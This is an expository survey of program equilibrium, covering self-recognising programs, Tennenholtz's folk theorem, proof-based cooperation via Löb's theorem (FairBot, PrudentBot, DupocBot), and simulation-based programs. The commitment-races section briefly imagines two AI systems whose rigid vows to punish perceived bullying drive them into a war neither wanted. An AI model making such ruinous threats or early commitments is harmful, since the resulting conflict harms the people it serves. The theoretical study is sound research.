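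Howard argues that two programs need not be identical to cooperate, in answer to the objection that two players with the same program are really one individual and so face no Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program could check only which subroutine the other uses for this game, and the two could differ in everything else. One could also write two different programs, P and Q, that cooperate only with each other and not with copies of themselves.

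### How a program can refer to its own text

Line 1 of CliqueBot needs the program's own text. In the small language that Tennenholtz defines, the term MYPROGRAM stands for that text. In a language without such a term, the program has to carry its own text, which seems impossible because a program that contained a full copy of itself would also have to contain the copy inside that copy, and so on without end.

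The way round this is to store only half the text and to rebuild the rest from it. Programmers call a program that can reproduce its own source code a *quine*. Howard gives a version in plain English. Let T be a list of instructions, and let the whole program consist of T followed by a second copy of T in quotation marks. The instructions in T are to check two things about the other program:

1. Its first part is the same as the text in quotation marks.
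2. The rest of it is that same text again, with quotation marks around it.

Only a program of the form T, "T" passes both tests, and the program doing the checking has this form itself. The checking program doesn't need to store a copy of its full source code, because T alone determines it.

Howard also wrote this out in BASIC, in 37 lines. The first 18 lines are instructions, the next 18 repeat them as data, and the last marks the end. The program first compares its data with the other program's instructions. It then puts the word DATA in front of each line of its data and compares the result with the other program's data.

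The method does not depend on BASIC. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, derives the existence of self-recognising programs from the second recursion theorem, a standard result about computation. Under this theorem, for any computable rule f with two inputs, there is a program e that gives the same result on any input x as f(e, x). A programmer can therefore write a program as if it already had access to its own source code. CliqueBot is the program e obtained when f returns "cooperate" if its two inputs are equal and "defect" otherwise.

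### Making sure that programs halt

If a program runs forever, it never returns an action, and the payoffs are undefined. CliqueBot always halts, because comparing two finite texts takes finite time. But a program equilibrium requires that no player can gain by submitting a different program, including one that never halts.

Tennenholtz deals with this by leaving loops out of his language. Each program runs through its instructions once, and every branch must end in an action. A player who submits a faulty program receives a very low payoff. The drawback is that a program in this language can only test whether another player's text equals some other text. Howard would instead impose a time limit or a maximum number of steps. Oesterheld also mentions treating any program that fails to halt as having taken a default action, such as defecting.

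### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The method works in any game with finitely many players and actions. A set of payoffs is *feasible* if the players can produce it with independent mixed strategies. It is *individually rational* if every player gets at least their minimax value, the lowest payoff the others can force on them. By Tennenholtz's theorem, the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are both feasible and individually rational.

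To achieve a given set of such payoffs, the players agree on mixed strategies that produce it. For each player i, they also agree on strategies the others can use to hold i to i's minimax value. They write all of these strategies into one program, and each player submits a copy. Each copy compares its source code with that of every other player's program. If they all match, it plays its part in the agreed strategies. If player i's program differs, it plays its part in punishing i.

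If every player submits this program, they all get the agreed payoffs. A player who alone submits anything else gets at most their minimax value, which is no more than their agreed payoff, so they gain nothing by switching. If several players deviate, the program punishes the one with the lowest number, but an equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by deviating alone.

The theorem also implies that no program equilibrium can give a player less than their minimax value, which is 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

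Theorems of this kind for repeated games are called *folk theorems*. Players in a repeated game deter defection by threatening to punish it in later rounds, but players in a program game need only one round, because their programs compare source code before they act. The threat is also believable even when carrying it out would hurt the punisher, since by then the program is already running.

### Many equilibria and no way to choose

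Let player 1 cooperate with probability p and player 2 with probability q, so that their payoffs are 3q − p and 3p − q. By the theorem, the players can reach any combination in which neither number is negative. Suppose both hand in a text with these instructions:

```
if the two texts differ:  defect
if I am player 1:         cooperate
if I am player 2:         cooperate with probability 1/2
```

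Player 1 then gets 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and player 2 gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. This arrangement heavily favours player 2, but it is an equilibrium because player 1 would get at most 0 by submitting a different program. The table shows some other equilibria.

| p | q | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2.67 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

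The same outcomes are also possible with the players' roles exchanged. The theorem gives no reason to expect one outcome over another. Even if we exclude outcomes that both players would give up for another, such as those in the last two rows, player 1's payoff can still be anything between 0 and 2.67.

This matters because the players have to choose the same text. Suppose each considers only the unequal text above and the equal text, which gives each player 2.

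| | Player 2 hands in the equal text | Player 2 hands in the unequal text |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hands in the equal text** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 hands in the unequal text** | 0, 0 | 0.5, 2.5 |

If they choose differently, each program finds a mismatch and defects. Both players want to avoid that, but player 1 prefers the equal text and player 2 the unequal one. In a game as symmetrical as this one, equal shares are an obvious choice. When the players' positions differ, several divisions may seem fair.

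### The race to commit first

Now suppose player 2 can publish its text before player 1 has chosen, and cannot withdraw it. Player 1's best reply is to copy it, which gives player 1 0.5 instead of 0. Player 2 can do even better by publishing a text in which its own program cooperates with probability 0.34. Player 1 then gets 0.02 by copying, still more than 0, and player 2 gets 2.66. Player 1 could have got 2.66 by publishing the equivalent text first, so each player has a reason to publish before the other.

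In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this happens quite generally among agents who choose only by expected consequences. Such agents make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and they give in to credible threats because they disregard how the threats came about. His simplest example is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

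Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other before committing, not on clock time, because an agent adapts to the commitments it already knows about when it chooses. An agent that expects others to study it therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought for long. Resolving in advance to refuse unfair demands, as an FDT agent refuses blackmail, is a commitment of this kind. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These two standard definitions of a fair division agree in symmetrical games but not in all games. Years later the systems meet, and their commitments force them into a war that neither wanted.

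Kokotajlo doubts that capable agents would avoid this problem by foreseeing it and committing to something better. He argues that they would weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the benefit of committing early, and that the benefit of committing early would lead them to commit sooner than is good for them collectively. He suggests that ruinous threats are rare among people because people cannot bind themselves by altering their own code. He says he holds these claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is large.

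*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that an agent could escape such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days its author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the argument, but still held a much weaker view, that the proposal might keep a small clash between commitments from turning into a disaster.

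### One added comment

CliqueBot can also fail when both players want the same outcome. Suppose player 2 adds a comment, a line that the computer ignores:

```
1  # written by player 2
2  if other_program = my_program then
3      return Cooperate
4  end if
5  return Defect
```

Player 1 submits the original. Each program finds that the texts differ, so both defect and the players get 0 each instead of 2. Howard noticed that a few extra spaces have the same effect. The population would then divide into groups that cooperate internally but defect against one another over tiny differences, which he thought also happens in the real world.

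The programs could delete comments and spaces before comparing, but the comparison would still fail if someone had named a variable differently or put two lines in another order. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in a paper also called *Program Equilibrium*, consider a program that cooperates if the other program behaves the same way it does, whatever its text. They regard this as unrealistic because the program would need a general way to tell whether two programs behave the same, and no method can decide that for all programs.

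Nakayama proves that a program can recognise a whole family of similar programs if there is a mechanical test for similarity. But no such program can determine in general whether the program it faces also recognises a family by the same test, so two such programs from different families may still defect against each other.

A looser test than CliqueBot's would accept more partners, but it would have to exclude programs that resemble a cooperator and then defect. Howard compares CliqueBot with the "green-beard effect" in biology, in which a gene gives its carriers both a visible label and a tendency to help others with that label. A mutant with the label but not the tendency could exploit the rest. No program can exploit CliqueBot this way, because its label is the entire program, and anything with the same label behaves the same way.

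A player needs to know whether the other program will cooperate with the player's own. Comparing the two programs' source code answers this only when the code is identical. Otherwise, a program has to prove something about the other's code or run it.

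## Programs that prove things about each other

Two CliqueBots cooperate only if their texts match. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate. The proof is about what the other program does, so adding a comment or renaming a variable makes no difference.

### FairBot

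Their simplest program of this kind is FairBot. When it reads a program X, it follows this rule:

```
search for a proof that X cooperates with FairBot
if there is one:   cooperate
otherwise:         defect
```

FairBot's rule mentions FairBot itself, which is possible for the same reason CliqueBot can refer to its own text. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express claims like "program X cooperates when it reads program Y", as well as claims about what PA itself can prove.

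FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because it finds a short proof that CooperateBot will cooperate. If PA is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true, there is no proof that DefectBot, which always defects, will cooperate, so FairBot defects against it.

Soundness also makes FairBot *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only if there is a proof that the other program will cooperate, and if PA is sound, that program will. With the standard payoffs, FairBot therefore never gets −1, and no program can get more than 2 against it. So if two FairBots cooperate with each other, they form a program equilibrium.

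Two FairBots do cooperate with each other. Vladimir Slepnev proved this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The result isn't obvious, because each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and it looks as if neither search for a proof can succeed until the other has. Critch later put a version of this problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation (*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, 2016).

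### Löb's theorem

Write PA ⊢ P for the fact that PA proves the statement P. Write □P for the sentence "there is a proof of P in PA", expressed in PA's own language. Löb's theorem is

if PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

In words, if PA can prove that P would be true if P had a proof, then PA can prove P.

This is surprising because □P → P looks harmless whatever P is. Critch uses the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, as an example. Suppose the hypothesis is false. We would still like to say that it would be true if PA proved it. But if PA could prove that conditional, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the hypothesis, which is false. A sound system can therefore prove □P → P only when it can also prove P.

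If P is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. If PA proved this claim, it would also prove 0 = 1. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as a quine does. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ for which PA proves

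Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P),

so that Ψ amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then P". Assume that PA proves □P → P. The argument then has four steps, all of which PA can carry out itself.

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then □Ψ → P has a proof too, because it is equivalent to Ψ. PA can also check the proof of Ψ, so □Ψ has a proof. Together these give a proof of P.
2. So □Ψ → □P. By assumption □P → P, and therefore □Ψ → P.
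3. This last conditional is equivalent to Ψ, so PA has now proved Ψ.
4. PA can check that proof, which gives □Ψ, and P follows by step 2.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P has a proof, FairBot's search finds it and FairBot cooperates. PA can prove this from the code, so PA ⊢ □P → P. Löb's theorem then gives PA ⊢ P, so both programs find a proof of P and cooperate. Neither has to move first, because the argument relies only on what would follow if a search succeeded.

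We cannot show in the same way that they defect. That would require FairBot to defect when it finds a proof that it will defect, and its code has no such rule.

Two identical CliqueBots would also cooperate, so the more interesting case is two FairBots with different code. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Barasz and colleagues derive cooperation as follows.

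| PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|
| □B → A, and □A → B | The code of the two programs |
| (□A and □B) → (A and B) | Follows from the line above |
| □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of both statements yields a proof of each |
| □(A and B) → (A and B) | Combines the two previous lines |
| A and B | Löb's theorem |

The argument doesn't require the two programs to have similar source code, so they could even be written in different programming languages. They can also use different axioms, as long as they share enough of them for the argument to work. One FairBot could assume that PA is consistent and the other that it is inconsistent, and they would still cooperate. However, a FairBot that reasons from a false axiom may prove something false, so it loses its guarantee against exploitation.

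Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and displaying their answers at the same moment, so that neither display affects the other. No program can collect 3 instead of 2 by defecting against FairBot, although from a purely causal point of view one of the two could apparently do so. A program that displayed "defect" would have different code, and FairBot would find no proof that it cooperates. CDT leads to the same conclusion if the choice is which program to submit, as in any program game.

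### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, although it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues argue against counting this in FairBot's favour, using the common cold as an example. Someone with a cold would rather stay at home than infect their friends. The virus could have mutated into something much worse, but it hasn't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would feel obliged to repay it by going out and infecting people. If a player cares about CooperateBot's welfare, the payoffs should already reflect that.

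They therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates with a program X only if two conditions hold:

```
PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot
PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot
```

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable, as it does FairBot. The second makes PrudentBot defect against CooperateBot, because CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot.

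The second condition needs the stronger system because it depends on a proof search failing. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that FairBot defects here, PA would therefore have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem prevents. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot defects. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it could not prove that a copy of itself defects against DefectBot, and two PrudentBots would defect against each other.

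Once PA+1 has proved that the other program defects against DefectBot, PA can check that proof. Only the first condition remains, and it has the same form as FairBot's rule, so the derivation for two FairBots applies again. Each entry in the table is the payoff to the program in that row.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

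Barasz and colleagues prove that no simpler program can do as well without checking how X treats a third program, at least among programs that decide only by what PA can prove about how X treats them. If such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it in return. CooperateBot provably cooperates with it too. Since the program uses no other information, it must treat the two alike.

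No program, including PrudentBot, does best against every opponent, because for any program someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. TrollBot, from the same paper as PrudentBot, cooperates with exactly those programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues doubt that programs like TrollBot would arise naturally, but they did not find a satisfactory definition of the best program that excludes such cases. Their methods also do not help players agree on one of several good outcomes.

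### Proofs of limited length

FairBot and PrudentBot, as defined so far, could not run on a real computer, because a search through all possible proofs never ends if there is no proof to find. A practical version has to stop after checking every proof of up to k characters. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists, but not that it fits within that limit.

Critch proved a version of the theorem that does. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. In its simplest form, the result is that if the system proves

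□ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k,

then it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself". The code again ensures that a short enough proof of p(k) would make p(k) true, so two FairBots with the same large limit cooperate.

The proof fits within the limit because the system can prove the result for all large k at once, and that general proof has a fixed length. To apply it to a particular k, the system only adds a few lines that mention k, and the number of digits in k grows much more slowly than k itself. In binary, a trillion has only 40 digits. When k is large enough, the whole proof is far shorter than k characters.

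The argument also requires that when the system checks one of its own proofs, the checking proof is not too much longer than the original. Critch expected its length to grow roughly in proportion to the original's in a well-designed system. Duclaux and colleagues later proved a weaker bound for the system they use, in which the length grows at most like the sixteenth power of the original's. This is still enough, because the system only needs to check proofs that are very short compared with k.

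Critch's result also covers programs with different code and different limits. He calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever a short enough proof exists that the other program will cooperate. The permitted proof length increases with the length of the other program. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other if both limits are large enough. The theorem shows that such a threshold exists but does not give its value.

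### DupocBot and CupodBot

Critch and colleagues compare two programs with opposite defaults, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). DupocBot is FairBot with a limit on proof length.

```
DupocBot(k), on reading X:
  if a proof of at most k characters shows that X cooperates with me:
      cooperate
  otherwise:
      defect

CupodBot(k), on reading X:
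  if a proof of at most k characters shows that X defects against me:
      defect
  otherwise:
      cooperate
```

The limit on proof length matters even against DefectBot. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot has no room for any useful proof, so it cooperates and gets −1. If the limit is a billion characters, it finds a proof that DefectBot defects, so it defects too.

CupodBot seems nicer than DupocBot. It never defects against a program that cooperates with it, whereas DupocBot defects against any program whose cooperation it cannot prove. Yet for large k, two CupodBots defect against each other. One would expect them to cooperate, because each needs a proof before it will defect, and the search for one seems circular. Let p(k) be "CupodBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)". If there is a proof of p(k) within the limit, CupodBot finds it and defects, which makes p(k) true. The bounded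 version of Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. By the same reasoning, two DupocBots cooperate. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science what two DupocBots would do, and about 95 per cent predicted defection.

They suggest that organisations could learn from this. An organisation that is about to let a partner see how it works might do better with the policy "cooperate once we know they will" than with "cooperate until we know they won't". This extrapolates a long way from the theorems, which cover programs that find every proof up to a certain length, whereas people reading each other's bylaws don't search for proofs exhaustively.

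### When DupocBot meets CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperated, but they could not prove it. An argument from symmetry seems to support the conjecture. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, so the two should do opposite things when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would defect and CupodBot would cooperate.

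The argument has a gap, because swapping the two words in the programs does not swap them in the proof system. Suppose the system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1. A proof about one action might then be slightly longer than the corresponding proof about the other. One program's search could succeed while the other's reached the limit, so the programs might not do opposite things.

In a 2026 preprint, Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by choosing a system in which the two actions are interchangeable. They add two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. They measure a proof's length by its number of symbols, so swapping the two action symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A statement therefore has a proof within the length limit exactly when the statement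 with the two symbols swapped does.

One more step is necessary because a statement about DupocBot has to refer to DupocBot's code. If it referred to the code by a plain number, swapping the action symbols would leave that number unchanged, and the new statement would still be about DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program a name that contains the action symbols, so that the swap turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

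Therefore, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because DupocBot is unexploitable. So both fail. DupocBot then defects by default and CupodBot cooperates by default, whatever the limit.

For large limits, this completes the table of payoffs between the two programs.

| | Other player hands in DupocBot | Other player hands in CupodBot |
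|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| **CupodBot** | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A player who has to submit one of these two programs does better with DupocBot whatever the other player submits. If both players submit DupocBot, they get 2 each. The table contains the same four pairs of payoffs as the original Prisoner's Dilemma, but here the program that gets 2 against its own copy also gets 3 against the other program.

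The result depends on the chosen proof system. Critch and colleagues asked the question about any system that meets certain efficiency requirements, and many such systems treat the two actions differently. DupocBot may well defect against CupodBot in those systems too, but the exchange argument does not prove that it does.

### Checking the results by machine

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small core program checks every step. Their formalization is about 159,000 lines long and took about two months. AI agents wrote most of it, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved. Readers don't have to trust the agents, because Lean rejects invalid proofs. But Lean can't check whether the definitions describe the intended game. Duclaux and colleagues list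 ten definitions of their own that readers need to check for this. The formalization also relies on an existing library of formal logic.

Their work also showed that a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects", will defect against every program when its limit is large enough. Critch and colleagues had mistakenly given it as an easy example of a program that cooperates with CooperateBot. In formal logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would show that "I cooperate" is false, which would prove the conditional and make DIMCID defect. This holds whatever the other program does, so Löb's theorem implies that DIMCID always defects.

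### Searches that fail

Duclaux and colleagues examined 12 programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with itself. They determined the outcome for 69 pairs. The outcomes of the other nine all depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search fails.

One of these pairs is DupocBot and CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that the program it is reading is CupodBot. If it finds one it defects, and otherwise it cooperates. DupocBot is not CupodBot, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. But DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove within k characters that CupodTrollBot cooperates. To do that, it has to prove that the false statement "DupocBot is CupodBot" has no proof of up to k characters.

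If a statement has no proof of k characters or fewer, one can always prove that fact by listing every text of up to k characters and checking that none is a valid proof of the statement. That list would be far longer than k characters. A shorter proof may exist, but for some searches even the shortest is over the limit. Suppose that a program searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against a copy of itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. So in a sound system the search fails and the program defects, but the system has no proof of k characters or fewer that it does.

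It is unknown whether DupocBot can find the proof it needs about CupodTrollBot. If it can, the proof system can also prove, in about k characters, that no proof of up to about k characters leads to a contradiction. Logicians know that such a consistency proof cannot be extremely short, but according to Duclaux and colleagues, they do not know whether about k characters are enough. If the proof DupocBot needs fits within its limit, the two programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1.

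The same problem arises for PrudentBot when its proofs are limited. Critch and colleagues had asked whether a version with limited proofs exists. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one, but whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with itself, depends on the same unanswered question. The original PrudentBot could use PA+1 to prove that a search in PA fails. In Duclaux and colleagues' framework, every program searches for proofs in the same system and with the same limit, so PrudentBot has no stronger system in which to prove that another program's search fails.

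### What a program can prove about a neural network

The most basic practical difficulty is search time. Even with a two-symbol alphabet, there are more than 10³⁰ texts of 100 characters, and the proofs are much longer. For this reason, Duclaux and colleagues proved theorems about the outcomes instead of running their programs' searches. Critch and colleagues reply that a program need not try texts in alphabetical order. If the two players know a proof that their programs will cooperate, they can have both programs check it first, and the search ends almost at once. They conjecture that two DupocBots with a well-designed search could run on an ordinary computer.

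This helps only if someone can find a proof. That is feasible for FairBot because a single readable line of code determines what it does. A large neural network chooses its actions by calculating with billions of numbers learned in training, none of which corresponds to a rule like "cooperate if there is a proof". The methods described here are far from able to prove that such a network would cooperate with a particular program. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their toy programs and large networks, and hope that research into how networks work internally will help close it.

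As Critch and colleagues point out, DupocBot cooperates only if it can verify that the other program will cooperate. It defects against a program whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that program would have cooperated. A network that reliably cooperates would therefore get −1 against DupocBot, and two agents that each demanded proof about the other's network would both defect.

One response is to require less certainty. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.8 when q is 0.9. This allows for programs that behave randomly, but it still requires a proof about their probabilities, which is no easier to find for a large network.

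Critch and colleagues also argue that the agents might not need formal proofs. In their view, Löb's theorem depends on an agent being able to derive beliefs from other beliefs, and to reason about those derivations and the resources they require. An agent that learned its beliefs from data could in principle do this. They leave open how to make the idea precise. An agent that is confident the other will cooperate, but has no proof, can be wrong, so it would lose the guarantee that makes FairBot safe.

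An agent could also leave the final choice to a short program that others can analyse, and use the network for everything else. This resembles Howard's suggestion that programs compare only the subroutine they use for the game. The other side would have to be sure that the network could not override the short program. If it cannot be sure, it can still run a copy of the whole agent and see what the copy does.

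## Programs that run each other

Running a program is often the easiest way to find out what it will do, and this works for neural networks as well as for short programs. Duclaux and colleagues note that a successful run is a kind of proof, because it establishes how the program behaves. So a simple program for the Prisoner's Dilemma could run the other player's program with its own code as the input, then copy the resulting action.

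This works if only one player does it. If player 1 publishes such a program first, player 2 gets 2 by submitting a program that cooperates and 0 by submitting one that defects. If both players submit such a program, program 1 runs program 2, which runs program 1, and so on, so neither program ever finishes.

### Cooperating without looking

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, removed the infinite loop by adding a small probability ε of cooperating without running anything. He called the result the ε-grounded FairBot. On reading a program X, it follows this rule:

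```
with probability ε:  cooperate
otherwise:           run X on my code and copy its action
```

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1. One possible run of program 1 goes as follows.

1. Program 1 draws a random number and, as happens nine times in ten, goes to the second line. It starts a copy of program 2 and waits.
2. The copy of program 2 makes its own draw and also goes to the second line. It starts a copy of program 1 and waits.
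3. This copy of program 1 draws a number below 0.1, so it cooperates at once.
4. The copy of program 2 copies that action, and program 1 copies it in turn.

Meanwhile, program 2 works through its own chain, which may differ in length. Every chain ends when a run reaches the first line and cooperates, and the other runs pass that action back unchanged. The two programs therefore cooperate with probability 1, however small ε is.

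Each run has a probability ε of being the last, so a chain contains 1/ε runs on average, counting the first. When ε is 0.1, the average is 10 runs, and about one chain in 200 has more than 50.

Oesterheld discussed this running time with Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Filan thought the back-and-forth was wasteful, because the time a proof-based FairBot needs does not grow as ε shrinks. Oesterheld largely agreed, but suggested that software could analyse both programs before running them, detect that every chain ends in cooperation, and skip the chain.

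### The likeness to tit for tat

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the strategy *tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The ε-grounded FairBot does the same in a series of simulated rounds. The innermost run corresponds to the first round, and each run outward from it corresponds to the next round. Only the actions of the two outermost programs affect the payoffs.

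Oesterheld generalised this to other two-player games. His method turns any repeated-game strategy that reacts only to the opponent's last move into a program for playing the game once. The program inherits properties of the strategy, such as how far an opponent can exploit it. The method can't convert strategies like *grim trigger*, which defects forever after the opponent defects once, because they need a longer history than one simulation provides.

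### When cooperation is the best reply

Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability q when it reads the ε-grounded FairBot, and does so whether it is the real program or a simulated copy. The FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With the standard payoffs, the opponent can expect

3(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 3ε + q(2 − 3ε).

If ε is below 2/3, this rises with q, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. At 2/3, it earns 2 whatever it does. Above 2/3, it does better by defecting, because the FairBot too often cooperates without checking what the opponent does.

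Two ε-grounded FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium if neither player's ε is above 2/3. Oesterheld notes that one of the two values can be zero, since one program that sometimes stops is enough to end every chain.

A small ε costs computing time, and a large one costs money against a program that always defects.

| ε | Average runs against a copy | FairBot's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
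|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

The ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable, unlike the proof-based one, but it doesn't need to prove anything about its opponent's code. It also responds the same way to any two programs that behave identically, so adding a comment to an opponent's code doesn't change its response.

It also cooperates with CooperateBot, getting 2 when it could get 3. Oesterheld told Filan that he was unsure how bad this is. A sophisticated opponent might pick its program at random from a list in which the first program always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, and so on. A program that exploited the first would then lose the cooperation of the second. Someone who expects most CooperateBots to be mistakes has less reason to worry about losing that cooperation.

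Exploiting CooperateBot safely is also hard. The program would need to know whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected, but simulating the opponent shows only how it responds to the program as written. A programmer could add a check for opponents that never look at their input, but Oesterheld regards such checks as tricks that don't solve the general problem.

### Why three players are harder

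The natural extension to two opponents is to run both of their programs. Each run then starts two new runs with probability 1 − ε, for an average of 2 − 2ε. When ε is 0.1, the average is 1.8, so new runs start faster than old ones end.

Let h be the probability that a run ever finishes. Either it cooperates immediately, or both of the runs it starts have to finish, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

For ε below 1/2, the probability of finishing is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε), which is only 1/9 when ε = 0.1. Raising ε above 1/2 would fix this, but the programs would then cooperate more than half the time without looking at their opponent.

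Sometimes it is enough to run one opponent chosen at random. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting punishes everyone, because nobody needs to know who defected first. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer give a game in which it does not work:

- Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to every player including themselves, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector and nothing to anyone else.
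- Player 1 can leave the others alone, or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other.

If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 leaves them alone, everyone gets 6. If player 2 alone defects, it gets 11, a gain of 5. To deter this, player 3 has to defect in return, which lowers player 2's payoff by 3, and player 1 has to fine player 2 as well, bringing the total loss to 6, more than the gain.

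Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program and finds that it defects. Player 2 may have defected unprovoked, or its program may be punishing a defection it found when it simulated player 3. If player 1 fines the wrong player, the culprit receives the payoff of 3. Cooper and colleagues show that no choice of probabilities for simulating each player solves this problem.

### Stopping every simulation at the same point

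Their solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program finds T, the count of numbers that come before the first one below ε. If T is 0, the program plays an opening action. Otherwise it runs all the players' programs, including its own, on shorter lists made by removing between 1 and T numbers from the front.

For example, let ε be 0.1 and let the list begin 0.63, 0.42, 0.05.

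| List the program receives | T | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, … | 0 | Plays its opening action |
| 0.42, 0.05, … | 1 | Finds out what everyone does with the list above, then acts |
| 0.63, 0.42, 0.05, … | 2 | Finds out what everyone does with both lists above, then acts |

The simulated programs all stop at 0.05, so the simulations never go more than T levels deep. Each program gets a full history of a simulated repeated game, so player 1 can now see who defected first. A simulated program cannot determine how many numbers have been removed from the front of its list, just as a player in a repeated game may not know which round will be the last.

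The programs would still repeat many of the same simulations, and if they rerun every one, the average running time can be infinite even though every run finishes with probability 1. If they store and reuse the results, the average running time is finite, and it grows no faster than some fixed power of 1/ε, provided each program can decide quickly how to respond to a history.

With a shared list, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem close to Tennenholtz's. Programs of this kind can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minimax value. These include payoffs that require the players to coordinate through a shared random event, which Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover.

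*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) derives a folk theorem in a different way. The players jointly watch a simulation of their own game, in which the simulated players may watch a further simulation, and so on. Each simulation produces actions only after all the deeper ones have finished, so the game with these simulations is strategically equivalent to a repeated game. Like the shared list, joint simulation needs a facility that all the players can use.

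### What private random numbers cannot do

Without a shared list, each program uses its own random numbers in the simulations it starts. When program 1 simulates program 2, the copy therefore uses different numbers from the real program 2. The simulation shows what program 2 might do, but the real program may do something else.

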